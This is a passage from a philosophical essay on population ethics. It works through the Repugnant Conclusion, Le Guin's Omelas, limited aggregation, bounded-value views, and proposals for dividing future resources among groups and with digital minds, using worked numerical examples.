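Region 1 scores higher than before because its richer member's rise from 80 to 120 outweighs the poorer member's loss and the wider gap between the two. But the poorer member has also fallen further behind the two people in region 2, and the richer one has moved further ahead of them. These gaps between regions count in the world's score, and they are enough to lower it.

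A prioritarian sum can't produce this result, since each person adds an amount that depends only on their own welfare. Foster and Shorrocks proved that, given technical conditions such as continuity, every subgroup-consistent measure of poverty ranks populations in the same way as some sum or average of separate individual contributions. Subgroup consistency is closely related to separability, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that gaps between people matter in themselves.

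In the 1997 edition of *On Economic Inequality*, which includes an annexe written with Foster, the economist Amartya Sen questioned whether it is always reasonable to assess one group without regard to people outside it. A person's deprivation may depend partly on how others live, and those others may belong to a different group. If the person at 10 has to compete for housing with people from region 2, the position of the people from region 2 is relevant.

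Sen's doubt is strongest for regions in close contact, though even there we could include the effects of competition in each person's welfare instead of adding a penalty for the gap. The doubt is much weaker for regions with no contact. It is hard to believe that a change that makes region 1 better on balance makes the world worse because two people across an ocean that nobody has crossed have a welfare level of 50. Only someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to accept that.

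### Adding a poorer region

So far the same people have existed in every state of the Divided World. Suppose instead that a billion new people settle a distant planet and live at 10, without affecting anyone on Earth. Adding them to the four-region world raises the total from 360 billion to 370 billion but lowers the average from 36 to 33.6. With a critical level of 25, the score falls from 110 billion to 95 billion. The settlers have lives that are a little good for them, and nobody else knows about them, so it is puzzling that their existence could make the world worse.

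This puzzle is part of a famous argument in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 2004) summarises the argument and adds another version. Parfit calls the worlds A, A+ and B, but they are called P, P+ and Q here to avoid confusion with the four regions. The numbers are illustrative, and the scores are in billions.

| World | People and welfare | Total | Average | Score with a critical level of 25 |
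|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 750 |
| P+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 50 | 1,500 | 75 | 1,000 |
| Q | 20 billion at 80 | 1,600 | 80 | 1,100 |
| Z | 10,000 billion at 1 | 10,000 | 1 | −240,000 |

The argument goes as follows:

1. P+ differs from P only because extra people live across an uncrossed ocean. Their lives are well worth living, they harm nobody, and no injustice made them worse off. P+ is therefore not worse than P.
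2. Suppose the environment changes so that everyone in P+ lives at 80, with the ocean still uncrossed. Ten billion people lose 20 points each, and ten billion who were worse off gain 30. This is an improvement in both total welfare and equality.
3. People then cross the ocean and become one population, Q. Nobody's welfare changes, so Q is better than P+.
4. If Q is better than something that is not worse than P, then Q is not worse than P.

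Most people still think that Q is worse than P, since everyone in Q is worse off than everyone in P. Parfit calls this conflict the Mere Addition Paradox. Repeating the steps leads towards Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit describes these lives as containing no suffering, but nothing good except "muzak and potatoes". The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that some such population would be better than ten billion people with a very high quality of life.

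Parfit points out that both groups could have existed from the start, with no later change. This is his reply to the suspicion of a trick, which arises because adding the poorer group seems to lead to losses for the richer one. Even without any change, we can ask whether it would have been better if the poorer group had never lived, and whether equalising the two groups' lives would have been an improvement.

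His other version is harder to reject. In it, humans have settled thousands of planets, and on most of them people have a quality of life of 45. People on two of the planets are at 105, but they would have been worse off if no other planets had people. Adding the many poorer planets therefore makes everyone who would have existed anyway better off. The best-off group then loses a little while an equally large poorer group gains much more, and this happens repeatedly. Each step looks like an improvement, but the result is again a vast population with lives barely worth living.

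On the total view, every step is an improvement and Z is the best world in the table. Huemer (2008) accepts this in *In Defence of Repugnance* and argues that our intuition against the conclusion is among the best candidates for revision. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, a forum post named after residents who oppose new building near their homes, offers one reason to distrust the intuition. We tend to imagine ourselves among the fortunate few in P and don't want to lose our place there. This may explain part of the intuition, but someone who would live in neither world could still find Z bleak.

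Giving extra weight to the worse off does not let prioritarians avoid the conclusion that enough people with welfare just above zero would be as good as a smaller population with much better lives. If the value of a life is √(welfare + 100) − 10, so that a life at zero adds nothing, about 830 billion people at 1 would be as good as ten billion at 100, fewer than the trillion that the total view requires.

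On the average view, adding the poorer group is a mistake because it lowers the average from 100 to 75, and the later move to 80 is an improvement. But Parfit points out that the average could also rise if only the best-off nation, such as the Norwegians, had children in future. This would improve no one's life. Similarly, we don't help the worst-off people by arranging for them never to exist.

The critical-level view with a level of 25 permits the steps to P+ and Q, since people at 50 are above it. It blocks the chain only when the new people would live below 25. Greaves points out that this implies a weaker version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which, for instance, 751 billion people at 26 would be better than ten billion at 100. Raising the critical level makes this conclusion easier to accept, but then adding people with fairly good lives makes the world worse. It can even be worse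 than adding people with bad lives. With a level of 25, adding a billion people at −10 would lower the total by 35 billion points, while adding ten billion at 20 would lower it by 50 billion.

In *Parfit's Puzzle*, Kitcher (2000) tries a compromise between total and average welfare. In its simplest form, a world's value is its total welfare until the population reaches a threshold. Above that, its value is average welfare multiplied by the threshold number. With a threshold of 12 billion, P scores 1,000 billion and P+ 900 billion, so the new group makes the world worse. With a threshold of 15 billion, P+ scores 1,125 billion, so the new group makes it better. Kitcher doesn't think any single threshold is right. He would rank one world above another only if it does at least as well at every admissible threshold and better at some, which leaves some pairs unranked.

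In *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, Rendall (2012) accepts the early additions but argues that later ones make the world worse. He imagines Robinson, who lives well alone, and a million people in a cold sweatshop whose lives are barely worth living. If Robinson joined them, they could all have heating, padded chairs and a radio. Rendall thinks a world with only Robinson is better than one where everyone works in the heated sweatshop, because anyone would choose one good life over any number of such lives. But once the million exist, it would be wrong to refuse them heating for Robinson's sake. He concludes that adding them is bad because it makes it better to move to an outcome that is worse than the original.

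This explains how inequality could count against a new region without being bad in itself. The explanation works best when someone can redistribute between the two populations. If the ocean is uncrossable and nobody can help, it seems strange for an improvement that will never happen to count against the million workers.

How a new region came about may matter more for judging its founders than for judging the world. Parfit once thought that the badness of the inequality in P+ could depend on how it arose, but he withdrew the claim in *Acts and Outcomes*. There he describes a woman who could have no child, a child with a mild disability, or the same child without the disability. Plausibly, it is permissible for her to have no child, but wrong to have the child without preventing the disability. Similarly, a government may wrong a new region's people if it gives them lives at 50 when it could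 have given the same people lives at 80, even if their existence doesn't make the world worse.

Parfit tentatively avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by denying that gains in welfare can always make up for the loss of the best things in life. If Mozart's music disappears at one step and Haydn's at the next, perhaps we should stop before losing Mozart, however much the worse off would gain. Parfit admits that this view sometimes seems crazy to him, partly because music runs in a fairly smooth series from best to worst, with no obvious place for a sharp break. He rejects the idea that preserving the best things always matters more than preventing great suffering, and he assumes that none of the worlds in the argument contains such suffering. That assumption doesn't hold in the four-region world, where a billion people live at −40.

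## Whether good places can make up for a terrible one

On the total view, the four-region world's score is the 400 billion points of happiness in A, B and C minus the 40 billion points of misery in D. This assumes that happiness in A can make up for misery in D, although nobody in D gets any of it. Some philosophers accept this without conditions. Others accept it only if misery counts for more than happiness, or only when the losses on both sides are similar in size. A few hold that no amount of happiness anywhere could make up for lives like those in D.

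### The child under the city

Ursula K. Le Guin (1973) explored the question in a short story, *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, about a joyful city without kings, slaves or soldiers. In a locked cellar room, a child of nearly ten sits naked in its own filth and lives on half a bowl of corn meal and grease a day. All the citizens know that the child is there, and that their friendships, harvests and even weather depend on its misery. If anyone took it out and comforted it, everything good about Omelas would end within the hour. Nobody may even speak a kind word to the child. Most young people who see it weep or rage, then come to accept the arrangement, but a few walk out of the city alone and never return.

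Le Guin took the idea from the philosopher William James, who imagined millions of people kept happy on condition that one "lost soul" lived in lonely torment. James thought we would feel at once that accepting such a bargain was hideous.

The story mentions only "thousands" of happy people, so suppose that ten thousand citizens live at 90 and the child at −100, and that all 10,001 would live at 20 if the bargain ended. The total is 899,900 points with the bargain and 200,020 without it. Ending the bargain would give the higher total only if misery counted at least about 7,000 times as much as happiness. Few people who recoil from Omelas would weigh misery that heavily, so they are probably objecting to something other than the total.

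In *Ursula Le Guin’s “The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas”*, Spencer Case (2022) suggests what might be wrong with the bargain in Omelas, where the city's happiness depends on one child's suffering. A utilitarian would approve of the bargain if it created more happiness overall. But Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people as mere instruments, and the citizens treat the child as one. Case then raises a difficulty for Kant, which is that it seems right to distribute an effective vaccine even when we can predict that a few people will react badly to it. Kant's defenders can answer that the vaccine would protect everyone else just as well if nobody reacted badly, whereas the happiness of Omelas depends on the child's suffering. Case's other example, drafting people to fight a just war, is harder to answer because an army does use its conscripts as instruments.

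Omelas is happy because the child in the cellar is miserable, but nothing about the four-region world implies that A is happy because D is miserable. A might do just as well if D's regime fell. If prisoners in D mined the metals for A's computers, A would be living off their misery, and the Kantian complaint would apply. Without such a link, the people of A may still be wrong to leave D alone, but they aren't using anybody. They might also be able to free D with little sacrifice, while the citizens of Omelas would lose their happiness by freeing the child. Someone can therefore condemn Omelas and still think that happy lives in A make up for miserable ones in D.

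Case points out that the people who walk away could have freed the child and didn't. A citizen of A who emigrated in protest would do just as little for the people of D.

### Making up for misery point by point

The best argument for full compensation is that we already accept it in smaller matters. City planners know that somebody will eventually die on a new road, but they build it anyway because millions of people will get home sooner. If no amount of ordinary benefit could make up for a terrible harm, nobody should build roads. The comparison with D is imperfect, though, because drivers share both the benefit and the risk, while people born in D never had a chance of living in A, unless we imagine, as Harsanyi did, that they might have been anyone.

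The total view also has some very hard cases. Here they are with lives like those in D (populations are in billions of people, totals in billions of points):

| | Better on the total view | Total | Worse on the total view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Repugnant Conclusion | 1 at −40 and 1,041 at 1 | 1,001 | 10 at 100 | 1,000 |
| Creating Hell to Please the Blissful | 1 at −40 and 41 at 90 | 3,650 | 41 at 89 | 3,649 |
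| Negative repugnant conclusion | 1 at −40 | −40 | 41 at −1 | −41 |

In the thought experiment Creating Hell to Please the Blissful, a billion people live in misery so that 41 billion who were already blissful can be one point happier. In *Answers in population ethics were published long ago*, Knutsson (2024) says such trade-offs may be the most important issue in population ethics, and complains that writers often discuss Parfit's milder Repugnant Conclusion instead.

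Nebel's *Totalism without Repugnance* (2022) argues that the negative repugnant conclusion undermines a popular defence of the ordinary repugnant conclusion. Defenders often say that a life barely worth living is better than we suppose, perhaps about as good as the life of an affluent Westerner today. If so, a life at −1 is only slightly worse than an affluent Westerner's, and it is very hard to believe that enough such lives would be worse than billions of people being tortured all their lives.

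### Counting misery for more

A moderate response is to let happiness compensate for misery, but require more happiness to offset the same misery. If each point of misery counts *w* times as much as a point of happiness, the four-region world scores 400 − 40*w* billion. The uniform world stays at 350 billion, because nobody there lives below zero.

| Weight on misery | Four-region world (billions) | Uniform world (billions) |
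|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 350 |
| 1.25 | 350 | 350 |
| 2 | 320 | 350 |
| 10 | 0 | 350 |

The uniform world is better at any weight above 1.25, and at weights above 10 the four-region world is worse than a world with no people.

Justifying a weight of 1.25 requires an argument that misery matters more than an equal amount of happiness. Many people would refuse an hour of the worst possible pain even if ten hours of the greatest joy came with it. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, similarly calls it intuitively plausible that the worst achievable world is much more bad than the best is good. But these intuitions might only mean that the worst pains lie further from zero than the greatest joys, which the welfare scale already reflects.

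Prioritarians make a similar argument about everyone who is badly off, including people above zero. A weight that applies only below zero creates a sudden jump at zero. If misery counts double, raising a man from −1 to 0 is twice as good as raising him from 0 to 1, though the two gains may feel almost the same to him. The hard cases also still arise, but with larger numbers. With a weight of 10, Creating Hell to Please the Blissful takes 401 billion blissful people instead of 41 billion.

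The threshold of 1.25 applies to lives that are below zero as a whole. A life at 35 could contain 60 points of happiness and 25 of suffering, so someone who gave extra weight to every painful hour would also have to lower the uniform world's score.

### Losses too small to count

We could also refuse to add up losses that are trivial compared with the harm they would prevent, instead of changing how much good it takes to make up for that harm. The standard example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). As Politika, an online publication, retells it, Jones has an accident in the transmitter room during a World Cup match that millions of people are watching live. He is getting very painful electric shocks, and rescuers can stop them only by interrupting the broadcast for about fifteen minutes. Suppose Jones loses 10 points from the shocks and each viewer would lose a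 hundred-thousandth of a point from the interruption. On the total view, we should leave Jones there if more than a million people are watching.

Scanlon thought that people must object to a principle on their own behalf, and no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as serious as Jones's. But comparing complaints one at a time goes wrong when they are almost equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice, based on Parfit's work, between sparing one person a hundred years of agony and sparing a million people the same agony for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has the strongest complaint, but sparing the million seems clearly better.

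Limited aggregation is the view that numbers should count in the second case but not in the first. Scanlon suggested that smaller harms can add up if they are serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, made this into a principle. In the simplified form used by Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, it works like this:

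1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help, and the claim is stronger the more that person would gain.
2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
3. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Voorhoeve tests whether a smaller harm is relevant by asking whether people may spare themselves that harm instead of saving a stranger from a larger one. A woman may save herself from permanent paralysis instead of saving a stranger from death, but she may not let the stranger die to spare herself a headache. Steuwer explains in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* that if people with headaches may not favour even themselves over someone who is dying, they can hardly complain when a rescuer doesn't favour them.

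Limited aggregation may favour keeping the four-region world, even though people in D have the strongest claims against it. Moving to the uniform world would give each person in D 75 points and each person in C 15, while each person in A would lose 55 and each person in B 25. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least half as strong as the strongest one competing with it. The claims in A and D are then relevant, but those in B and C are too weak. That leaves 75 billion points in favour of the uniform world and 110 billion against. On this view, we should therefore keep the four-region world, by a wider margin than on the total view.

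Losing 55 points is much more serious than missing fifteen minutes of football. Voorhoeve's full version could give a different result, because it also makes a claim stronger the worse off the claimant is. If this doubled the strength of each claim in D to 150, a loss of 55 would be too small to be relevant, and the uniform world would rank higher.

Limited aggregation protects D better when each person elsewhere would lose only a little. Suppose a trillion people lived at 90 and each would lose a tenth of a point if we freed D. Together they would lose 100 billion points and D would gain 75 billion, so on the total view we should leave D as it is. On limited aggregation, a loss of a tenth of a point is too small to count, so we should free D.

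Limited aggregation does not protect the child in Omelas, however. With the numbers above, the child would gain 120 points from being freed, and each of ten thousand citizens would lose 70. Those losses are large enough, compared with the child's gain, to be added together, and they total 700,000. Le Guin weakens the child's claim further by having the citizens come to believe that the child is too damaged to benefit much from freedom. A defender of limited aggregation who condemns Omelas therefore needs a separate objection to using the child.

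The method also has a problem with mixed groups, found by Patrick Tomlin and reported by Rüger. Suppose losing a life counts for 100 points, a leg 30 and a finger 10, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim on either side.

| | First group | Second group | Relevant claims | Whom we should save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ann arrives | 40 people losing a finger | 10 people losing a leg | 400 against 300 | First group |
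| After Ann arrives | The same 40, and Ann, who is dying | 10 people losing a leg | 100 against 300 | Second group |

Ann's arrival makes the fingers irrelevant, which absurdly implies that we should abandon the first group because it now includes someone who is dying. We can avoid this result by comparing each claim only with those on the opposite side, but then a claim can count on one side while an equally strong claim on the other does not.

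Rüger proposes a simpler rule. If one person has much more at stake than anyone on the other side, that person has a veto. Otherwise, we add up what is at stake on each side. This gives the right answer about Ann's group, which now has 500 points at stake against 300. But suppose we must choose between Ann and twenty people who would each lose a finger. Ann has a veto, so we save her. If one person who would lose a leg joins each side, the veto lapses and we should let Ann die, because 230 points are at stake against 130. Rüger accepts both this result and that limited aggregation isn't separable, because the force of a claim depends on which claims oppose it.

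In *Always Aggregate*, Horton (2018) argues that every view of this kind faces a dilemma. Either a losing group may become the winner even though its rival has gained more and stronger claims, or two choices that each favour one side may favour the other when combined. In *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, Hart (2025) replies that this is neither fatal nor a dilemma. At the least, the view has to give up some very natural ideas about adding people to a group.

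Rüger and Steuwer both treat limited aggregation as a theory of what we should do. Rüger thinks we can rank outcomes by adding everything up and still have a duty to choose the worse one, because someone's claim to be helped is so strong. A government could therefore believe that a world with D was better overall and still have a duty to rescue D's people.

### Misery that nothing makes up for

Knutsson rejects compensation between people altogether. He admires a theory by Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. If we count misery as welfare below zero, the uniform world has none, so on this theory it is better than the four-region world however happy A becomes. The best argument for this view is that happiness in A does nothing for anyone in D, so doubling A's population would give a woman in D no more reason to accept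 her life.

Knutsson also quotes Christoph Fehige, who compares a life in which every preference is satisfied to a barrel filled to the rim. One frustrated preference takes out a glass of water, but nothing can make the barrel more than full. If that is right, good lives have no surplus that could make up for bad ones. Knutsson agrees that there is no such thing as positive welfare. Most people will find this hard to believe, since someone who has just fallen in love seems to have positive welfare.

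A misery-first ranking also faces hard cases. It ranks a world with ten billion people at 90 and one person at −1 below a world with ten billion people at 1, because the first contains a little misery. No world contains less misery than an empty one, so if people at 35 have some miserable days, the empty world ranks above the uniform one too. Knutsson accepts that zero is the best population size, and replies that a view's seeming implausible to most people is almost no argument against it. This is partly fair, but his own case against compensation relies heavily on how implausible the Very Repugnant Conclusion seems, so he can't consistently give intuitions almost no weight here.

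A narrower view is that happiness can make up for all but extreme misery. Happiness in A could then make up for lives at −1 but not for lives at −40. The difficulty is deciding where extreme misery begins. If it begins at −30, enough happiness could make up for a trillion people at −29 but not for a single person at −31, although the two kinds of life are almost the same.

Nebel tries to draw the line by the kind of good a life contains. He gives each life one score for important things, which might include friendship and knowledge, and another for trivial things such as mild pleasures. He then adds up each score separately and compares the important totals first. Suppose A contributes 6 billion important points, B contributes 2 billion, C contributes none because its people have only mild pleasures, and D subtracts 5 billion. The important total is 3 billion, so the world is good. Without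 A, the total would be −3 billion, and no number of extra people in C could raise it.

This avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion if lives at 1 contain only trivial goods, while still letting excellent lives make up for horrible ones. Nebel thinks the simple version is too extreme, because even a tiny amount of an important good would outweigh any amount of a trivial one. Knutsson would reject even a refined version, because he finds it strongly objectionable to let splendid lives make up for hellish ones.

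### A ceiling on goodness

Bounded value is the idea that a world's goodness approaches a ceiling as we add more good. Forethought explains its appeal with a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy, free people live in our solar system. If value has no ceiling, a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of filling the universe with the best possible lives, and extinction otherwise, could be better than a guarantee of this utopia. Preferring the gamble seems fanatical to many people.

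A simple formula with a ceiling of 1 is

value = *x* / (*x* + 100)

where *x* is in billions of points. The first 100 billion points are worth 0.5, and 900 billion are worth 0.9. For misery we use the same formula with a minus sign, so the worst possible score is −1.

We can apply the formula in two ways. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the formula to the result. Separate aggregation applies the formula to the good and to the bad, and then adds the two scores.

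| | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Four-region world | 360/460 = 0.783 | 400/500 − 40/140 = 0.514 |
| Uniform world | 350/450 = 0.778 | 350/450 = 0.778 |

With joint aggregation, the four-region world is better because its total is higher. This rule ranks certain outcomes the same way the total view does, so the ceiling matters only when we compare gambles.

With separate aggregation, the uniform world is much better. The last billion points of happiness add little because the good lives have already brought the value of happiness much of the way to its upper limit, while D's misery starts from zero, where each point counts most. Even unlimited happiness in the other regions could raise the four-region world only to 1 − 0.286 = 0.714, below the uniform world's 0.778.

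This ranking depends on how quickly value approaches the ceiling. If we replace the 100 in the formula with 3,000, both worlds fall on the first, nearly straight part of the curve, and the four-region world is very slightly better even with separate aggregation.

Forethought makes a similar point about the whole universe. If the universe is enormous and contains many other civilisations, humans can move its value along only a tiny, almost straight stretch of the curve. With separate aggregation, the ranking of our two worlds would then depend on the balance of happiness and misery elsewhere. If the rest of the universe held equal amounts of each, the four-region world would be better. If it held twice as much happiness as misery, each point of misery in D would count about four times as much as a point of happiness, and the uniform world would be better. Nebel objects that this dependence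 violates separability. Applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes would avoid the dependence, though Forethought thinks such views have other major problems.

### A million galaxies and one star

Forethought's objection to joint aggregation begins with a future containing a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to cancel them. This future scores 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star, with a hundred billion people living at 90, contributes 9,000 billion points and raises the score to 0.989. The future now counts as almost perfect after a tiny shift in the balance, even though the million galaxies of misery are still there.

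The objection is strong, but much of its force comes from full compensation, the idea that happiness makes up for misery point for point. On the total view, too, the future with a million miserable galaxies is exactly as good as the utopia alone, because each has a total of 9,000 billion. The ceiling adds only that this total is close to the best possible. Someone who accepts full compensation has already accepted that the two futures are equally good, which is the stranger half of the result, so the objection is decisive only for people who reject full compensation anyway.

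Separate aggregation gives a sensible result for those galaxies, since the extra utopia barely changes the score. It gives a less plausible one for a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, all flourishing except one. If a hundred billion people around that star live at −90, they contribute −0.989, and the score of the whole civilisation drops from almost 1 to 0.011. Under any formula where one happy star system gets at least halfway to the ceiling and the curve for misery mirrors the curve for happiness, one miserable star system removes at least half of the universe's possible value.

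Forethought uses the example to argue that a near-best future is hard to reach on such a view. That difficulty doesn't make the view false. A hundred billion people in misery are a hundred times the population of D, and it isn't absurd to think that their suffering is a terrible flaw in any civilisation. It is harder to accept that 10²² utopias make up for that suffering hardly any better than one would.

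The way separate aggregation treats further misery seems worse. A second miserable star lowers the score by only about 0.005, about 180 times less than the first, although just as many people suffer there. Steuwer makes this objection to bounded value in general. If the badness of a serious harm levels off as more people suffer it, we eventually have almost no reason to save one more person from it. Forethought adds that near the floor, we might have to accept vast amounts of extra misery for a little happiness. This is a good reason to give up the floor, but not necessarily the ceiling.

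### Survival when misery has no limit

Forethought suggests that the least implausible bounded views aggregate good and bad separately, with a ceiling on good but no meaningful floor on bad. If we keep the formula for happiness and subtract 0.01 for every billion points of misery, without limit, the four-region world scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Happiness can never contribute more than 1, so any world with over 100 billion points of misery, the amount suffered by 2.5 billion people living as people do in D, is worse than extinction. That many people would be a quarter of the four-region world's population but a tiny fraction of a civilisation that filled a galaxy, and even there no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for their misery.

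Risk makes the problem worse. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the best achievable future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the worst achievable future −10,000. A one-in-10,000 chance of the worst future would then cancel out the value of an otherwise certain best future. Forethought warns that, for this reason, views may favour extinction if they limit how good a future can be but set a very low limit, or none, on how bad it can be.

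Doubting this view only partly reduces how bad the worst future looks. If someone divides their confidence equally between this view and two others on which the worst future is worth −1, the average value of that future is still about −3,334. But this average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Forethought finds that other ways of putting the views on a common scale can reverse which options rank best, so we shouldn't treat the average as decisive.

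Even someone who fully accepts an unlimited downside needn't conclude that humanity's survival is bad. Whether it is bad depends on how likely terrible futures are and on whether survivors could prevent misery that would otherwise continue, for instance among wild animals. Even if survival were bad, it wouldn't follow that anyone may cause extinction. Rüger holds that we may have to forgo the best outcome if reaching it would violate someone's rights, and killing billions of people who want to live would violate rights on an unprecedented scale.

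The view gives much clearer guidance about a world that does survive. Doubling the happiness in A, B and C would raise the four-region world's score from 0.4 to 0.489. Bringing the people of D from −40 up to zero, where their lives would be neutral, would raise it to 0.8.

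## Dividing the future among groups with different values

Every comparison so far has used one standard for all four regions, but the groups that hold territory may have different standards. One may want villages and temples on a familiar Earth, while another wants as many happy minds as the galaxies can support. Advanced AI might make it possible to settle other star systems, and several writers hope that dividing space among such groups would give each almost everything it wants.

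### Why both sides can get 99 per cent

Someone who wants to raise children, see friends and worship where their grandparents did would gain little from a second galaxy. Their values are saturating, meaning a modest amount of resources satisfies them almost completely. Values are linear if each extra galaxy is worth as much as the one before, as it is for someone who wants the largest possible sum of happiness.

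Let *x* be a group's share of all the resources that humanity can reach. For a group with saturating values, suppose that

satisfaction = *x* / (*x* + 0.0001)

For a group with linear values, satisfaction equals *x*. The table gives each group's satisfaction as a percentage of what it would have if it owned everything.

| Saturating group's share | Saturating group's satisfaction | Linear group's satisfaction |
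|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 99.99% |

If the saturating group takes 1 per cent, each group gets 99 per cent of what it could have had. Fighting over everything with even odds would give each an expected 50 per cent, even if the war destroyed nothing. Compared with the 1 per cent division, an equal split would leave the linear group 49 points worse off and the saturating group less than one point better off, though it may sound fairer.

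These percentages measure how far each group gets what it values, which may have little to do with how well anyone lives. For example, a group that values cathedrals for their own sake could be fully satisfied with a planet of empty ones.

Shulman and Bostrom (2021) propose such a division between humans and digital minds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They argue that some digital minds could get far more welfare than a human from the same resources, because they might run faster, cost less to keep alive or feel more intense pleasure. A simple utilitarian would then have to give these minds everything, even if humanity perished. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving them 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be over 90 per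 cent as good as giving humans everything, because the digital economy would be so rich. In the formula above, 0.01 per cent of resources gives only 50 per cent satisfaction, so they must think human wants saturate sooner. Replacing 0.0001 with 0.00001 in the formula would raise satisfaction to 91 per cent.

Shulman and Bostrom think such a bargain would be harder to keep than to describe. If digital minds could copy themselves freely and everyone received the same basic income, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live. The digital minds would also outnumber human voters and could change the property laws. One remedy is to create a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to design people so that they will consent, and answer that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences anyway. A tyrant who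 designed contented subjects could say the same, so this answer is convincing only if the minds would have good reasons to accept the bargain even if they hadn't been designed to.

### Utopias in layers

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay from October 2025, extends the idea to the whole cosmos, dividing it into concentric shells around the Earth. In the innermost shell, people still drive cars, work in ordinary jobs and go to parties at the weekend, but there is no extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies or live in simulations. The outermost shell contains whatever arrangement of matter some refined moral theory ranks highest, possibly with nobody there to experience it.

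The essay gives an example of bargaining between people who care mostly about nearby resources and people who care mostly about distant ones. Each side gets 100 points for controlling everything in the part of space it prefers and one point for controlling everything in the other part. If they split both parts equally, each side gets 50.5 points. If each takes the part it prefers, each gets 100 out of a possible 101. Nash bargaining, a standard method in economics, picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. Here it gives each side the part it prefers, which is 49.5 points better for each than the equal split. Both sides gain because they care about different places, even though neither side's values saturate.

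The result depends on what each side has before the bargaining starts. Suppose the second side already controls everything and has 101 points. If it gave up the Earth, it would lose one point and the other side would gain 100, but the other side has nothing to offer in return, so there is no deal.

The author thinks such a future requires four things, and gives each a rough probability:

1. Resources go to the people who care most about them (75 per cent).
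2. When the allocation happens, everyday values and more exotic ones have similar influence, and nothing else dominates (50 per cent).
3. People with the two kinds of values still want different resources (45 per cent).
4. The division lasts (30 per cent).

Multiplying these figures gives 5 per cent, though the author says 5 to 10 in reply to a commenter. Multiplication is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Stable values would help with both the third and fourth conditions. If the division had a 60 per cent chance of lasting once the first three conditions held, the overall figure would be 10 per cent.

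On the first condition, the author argues that markets, wars, negotiations and even an autocrat with mixed values would all lead to roughly the same division. This is plausible for markets and negotiations if both sides start with something to trade. The argument is much weaker for war, which one commenter expects to end with the winner taking everything. An autocrat who divided space this way would still rule all of it, so a world of shells could be a singleton.

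The third condition could fail because people's values change. After long conversations with a superintelligent AI, people who now care only about their families might come to care about simulated minds in distant galaxies. Attachments to Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges seem less likely to spread this way.

Wealth could have a similar effect without changing anyone's values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines someone who gets √*x* points from spending *x* dollars on basic goods, and 0.025 points from every dollar spent on some linear goal. This person spends the first 400 dollars on basic goods and the rest on the goal, so 96 per cent of a 10,000-dollar budget goes to the goal. If AI makes everyone enormously rich, most spending may therefore go to linear goals, even among people who care about them only a little. Those goals need not be good. People might build endless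 temples, for example, or collect galaxies as a hobby.

The author also admits some unease about calling a division fair when one group gets 99 per cent of the stars, but replies that counting stars is a poor way to measure what people receive. That seems right for satisfaction. But resources also give a group power, and a group with 99 times as much could break the agreement if it later wanted the Earth. Dividing time instead of space would be worse, since the people who held the Earth for the first million years would then have to hand it over.

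A more serious problem is that the author would block information from reaching the inner shells from further out, so that ordinary concerns there did not seem trivial. People on Earth would then have worse lives, by most measures of welfare, than people further out, and would not know that anything better existed. The author calls this unjust, and suggests moving people outward when they die if they would endorse this on reflection. Until they died, their welfare would still depend heavily on where they lived, and a right to leave would be of little use to them because they would not know of anywhere else to go.

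### Shares of territory and the value of the future

If groups divide space, the future could be partly good. Assadi and MacAskill (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, use this possibility to argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or anything else that drastically and permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Maxipok makes most sense if almost every possible future is either nearly worthless or extremely good.

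One argument for the all-or-nothing picture is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so a civilisation that failed to find and adopt it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Assadi and MacAskill point out that one group might adopt the best use while its neighbours didn't. If that group held 30 per cent of space and the others produced little of value, the future would be about 30 per cent as good as the best possible one. It could be much worse if the others produced misery.

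Shares of territory can then matter as much as survival. If extinction has a value of zero,

expected value = chance of survival × value if humanity survives

Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and groups that use resources well will hold 10 per cent of space. The expected value is 0.08. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.001, whereas raising those groups' share by one point adds 0.008. Raising their share might be much harder, though, and if they were going to hold 90 per cent of space, an extra point of survival probability would add slightly more than an extra point of share.

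Following Maxipok can even lower the expected value of the future. Assadi and MacAskill imagine a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but would lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. Following Maxipok would mean forming this government, even though doing so would lower the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

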